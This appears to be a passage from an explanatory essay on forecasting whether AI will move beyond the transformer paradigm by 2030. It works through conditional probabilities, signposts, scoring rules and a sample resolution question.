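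The best remedy is to ask several precise questions and a general one that resolves "yes" if any of them does. Suppose the chance of a new architecture is 10%, of a new training method 12%, and of parameters that keep changing after release 15%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.88 × 0.85, or about 33%. If the first two happen only when the third does, the chance is 15%. In any case, it can't exceed 37%, the sum of the three. The questions would still miss a shift of an unlisted kind, so they don't remove the catch-all hypothesis.

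### Linking the questions

A scenario usually connects several events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that scaling stalls by 2030. If it does, the forecaster sees a 40% chance of a shift by then, because laboratories will look harder for alternatives. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%. All these numbers are illustrative. The overall chance of a shift is:

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

Someone else might reach 19% by believing that a stall makes no difference to the chance of a shift. The two people would accept the same bets on a shift today. If scaling then stalled, the first would move to 40% and the second would stay at 19%. Asking both for the probability of a shift with and without a stall, as well as the total, reveals this disagreement before any stall happens.

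"Scaling stalls" also needs a definition, which can be based on a break in the trend of a capability index. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 15.5 points a year after April 2024, so a stall could mean a gain of less than eight points in a calendar year.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because forecasting sites usually cancel the question if the condition isn't met. Here, there is a 70% chance that no stall will happen and the 40% forecast of a shift given a stall will go unscored. It is better to forecast the chance of a stall and a shift together (12%) and the chance of a shift without a stall (7%). Both forecasts can be scored whether or not a stall happens, and a reader can recover the 40% by dividing the 12% by the 30% chance of a stall.

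*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, recommends conditional questions because officials who hear only that something has a 20% chance of happening learn little about whether their own decisions would change that chance. It suggests asking how AI timelines would differ under different investment or diplomatic policies.

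A forecast that a shift is more likely if governments double their funding for alternatives to the transformer doesn't show that the funding would cause the shift. Governments might double it because an alternative already looks promising, in which case the shift might have happened without the extra money. To isolate the effect of the funding, the question should specify that it increases for a reason unrelated to how promising the alternatives look.

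### Choosing signposts

A signpost is an observable event that is more likely if a scenario is under way than if it isn't. If the forecaster raises the chance of a stall from 30% to 50%, the chance of a shift rises from 19% to 25%. Suppose there is a sign that appears in 60% of cases where a shift is coming and in 15% of the others. When it appears, Bayes' rule gives:

0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.15) = 57%

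If the sign doesn't appear by its deadline, the chance falls to about 14%. People who watch for such signs tend to forget to make this downward adjustment. If seeing a sign would raise a forecast, not seeing it by the deadline must lower the forecast at least slightly.

The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees, a method for finding good signposts. Interviewers ask experts which earlier events would most change their minds about a distant outcome. Forecasters then estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. The result is a tree of linked questions, and the ones worth asking are those that should most improve the final forecast.

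One way to measure the improvement is by squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A forecaster who correctly gives a probability p will have an average squared error of p × (1 − p), which is 0.188 at 25%. The table compares three illustrative signposts that all start from a 25% forecast.

| How often the sign appears | Chance of seeing it | Forecast if seen | Forecast if not seen | Average reduction in error |
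|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 60% of shift cases and 15% of others | 26% | 57% | 14% | 0.037 |
| In 95% of shift cases and 80% of others | 84% | 28% | 8% | 0.006 |
| In 5% of shift cases and 0.1% of others | 1.3% | 94% | 24% | 0.006 |

The third sign, perhaps a laboratory's announcement that it is abandoning transformers altogether, would get a lot of attention. But it would be a poor signpost because it hardly ever appears. It is about as useful as the second sign, which appears nearly all the time.

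RAND's researchers want officials to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans. Their two examples are AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume AGI is far off. The researchers also think yearly assessments may be too slow and recommend watching many indicators continuously.

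The triggers are concrete enough to be useful but still open to interpretation. Anthropic's index put the share of its AI research that Claude leads under supervision at 26% in August 2026. Whether that is halfway to RAND's second trigger depends on how much autonomy "substantially automated" requires. Both triggers also measure AI progress regardless of its cause, so a paradigm shift would set them off only if it made AI much more capable.

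To help settle the disagreement about paradigms, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If the resulting models still do badly on unfamiliar problems that require long or causal reasoning, the case for a new architecture becomes stronger. This is the right kind of evidence, but to turn it into a resolution criterion, someone would have to name the problems and the score that counts as doing badly. The researchers admit that designing such tests is an unsolved problem.

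### Can a threshold do without the architecture?

The paradigm-independent theory that Genewein and colleagues recommend starts from Universal AI, which describes the most intelligent agent that is mathematically possible. Two of the report's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, used the theory in 2007 to define intelligence as a score:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce. V is the reward the agent earns in an environment on average, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 3-bit description therefore gets a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description gets 1/1,024. An agent scores well if it succeeds in many environments, especially simple ones.

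The formula has no terms for attention, parameters or training text, so it would apply equally well to a successor nobody has imagined. But no program can calculate K in every case, and nobody can test an agent in infinitely many environments, so no judge could use the score to settle a bet.

The theory is more useful as a guide to what to measure. Forecasters could ask how many examples a system needs before it masters an unfamiliar task, or how many moves it needs to learn a new game. People could answer these questions in 2035 without knowing how the system works. But a better transformer could also pass a threshold on such a measure, as GPT-6 Astra did when it matched people's efficiency at ARC-AGI-3. The measure can show that a new capability has arrived, so it works best alongside a question about the system's components, which can show whether a new method produced the capability.

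### Scoring the forecasts

The Rush–Frankle bet shows how little one result reveals about who forecasts well. If transformers still lead in January, Frankle wins, and the squared error will be 0.0004 for Metaculus's 98% forecast and 0.13 for Manifold's 64%. If they don't, the errors will be 0.96 and 0.41. The two forecasts are equally good if the true chance is 81%, halfway between them. A win for Frankle would favour the 98% forecast by only about 1.5 to 1 (0.98/0.64), while a win for Rush would favour the 64% forecast by 18 to 1 (0.36/0.02).

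Forecasters therefore need many questions to build up a record, and the questions must not be too easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Most short-term questions about the transformer have been this easy, since "no change" has been right every year. The sensible approach is to compare forecasters who answered the same questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus has compared AI systems with professional forecasters this way in four quarterly tournaments, and the professionals won each one by a large margin. Most claims that AI has caught up rely on questions whose answers were already known when the AI system was tested. Testing a method on the shifts of 2012 or 2017 has the same problem.

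A prediction's score means less when the prediction is loosely worded. The State of AI Report (2026) scores its predictions from the year before, including one that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on "a major leaderboard". It counted this as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on one ranking, for web development, but noted that this was not an overall lead. A prediction that a new architecture will top "a major leaderboard" would be just as easy to satisfy, because there are so many leaderboards.

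### One scenario, written out

The following scenario and its numbers are only an illustration of how the parts fit together. In 2027 and 2028, larger transformers bring smaller gains than before. A developer trains a large model that stores most of what it has read in a fixed-size summary, and finds that it learns as much as a transformer from the same amount of computation. Other developers copy the design, and by the end of 2030 such models are among the best on the market.

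The question is whether, on 31 December 2030, at least two of the five best AI models, from different developers, will have replaced a central part of the paradigm as it stood on 1 October 2026.

| Part of the question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Best models | The five publicly available models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index |
| New architecture | Fewer than half of the layers that pass information between tokens keep earlier tokens individually available. Layers that do this only for a recent stretch of text count as attention |
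| New training method | Predicting human-made data takes less than 10% of all the computation used in training |
| No more frozen parameters | Ordinary use changes the parameters of the version that most customers get. Saved notes and documents don't count |
| Mixed cases | One of the three changes is enough, but two partial changes don't add up to one. If the share of layers is between 45% and 55%, the judges use the share of parameters in those layers |
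| Evidence | The developer's technical report or independent tests. If a model's design stays secret, the next model in the ranking takes its place |
| Judges | Three researchers named before the question opens, with no job or shares in an AI company. They decide by majority before 31 March 2031, and the answer is "no" if they can't |
| Later changes | If Epoch stops publishing its index, the judges choose the closest substitute. Nobody changes the other rules |

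Requiring two developers makes this a question about adoption, so a single brilliant experiment won't settle it. The architecture rule depends on whether a layer keeps the earlier tokens or only a summary of them, not on what the developer calls the layer. Kimi Linear would pass this rule. Some people would call it an evolution rather than a paradigm shift, but they would still know what they were forecasting.

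The secrecy rule is the weakest, because if the leading companies disclose nothing, the judges could be left ranking only open models. Treating every secret model as a transformer would be simpler, but it would bias the answer towards "no" as companies became more secretive.

The forecaster can begin with the 19% from the linked probabilities and watch for these signs:

| Signpost | Chance if the scenario is under way | Chance if it isn't |
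|---|---|---|
| The best score on Epoch's index rises by less than eight points in 2027 or in 2028 | 45% | 25% |
| By the end of 2028, a developer reports that a model with one of the three changes matched its own transformer on the same budget, in a run of at least 10^25 operations | 70% | 25% |
| By mid-2029, a leading company sells a model with one of the changes as its main product | 60% | 10% |

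The forecast rises from 19% to about 40% if the second sign appears, and falls to about 9% if the deadline passes without it.

Suppose the third sign then appears. Multiplying by its full weight of 60 to 10 would raise the forecast from 40% to 80%, but that would count some of the same evidence twice. Companies seldom sell a new design without testing it first, so a successful test already makes a product more likely. If a product follows such a test in 65% of cases where the scenario is under way and 25% of cases where it isn't, the forecast rises only to about 63%.
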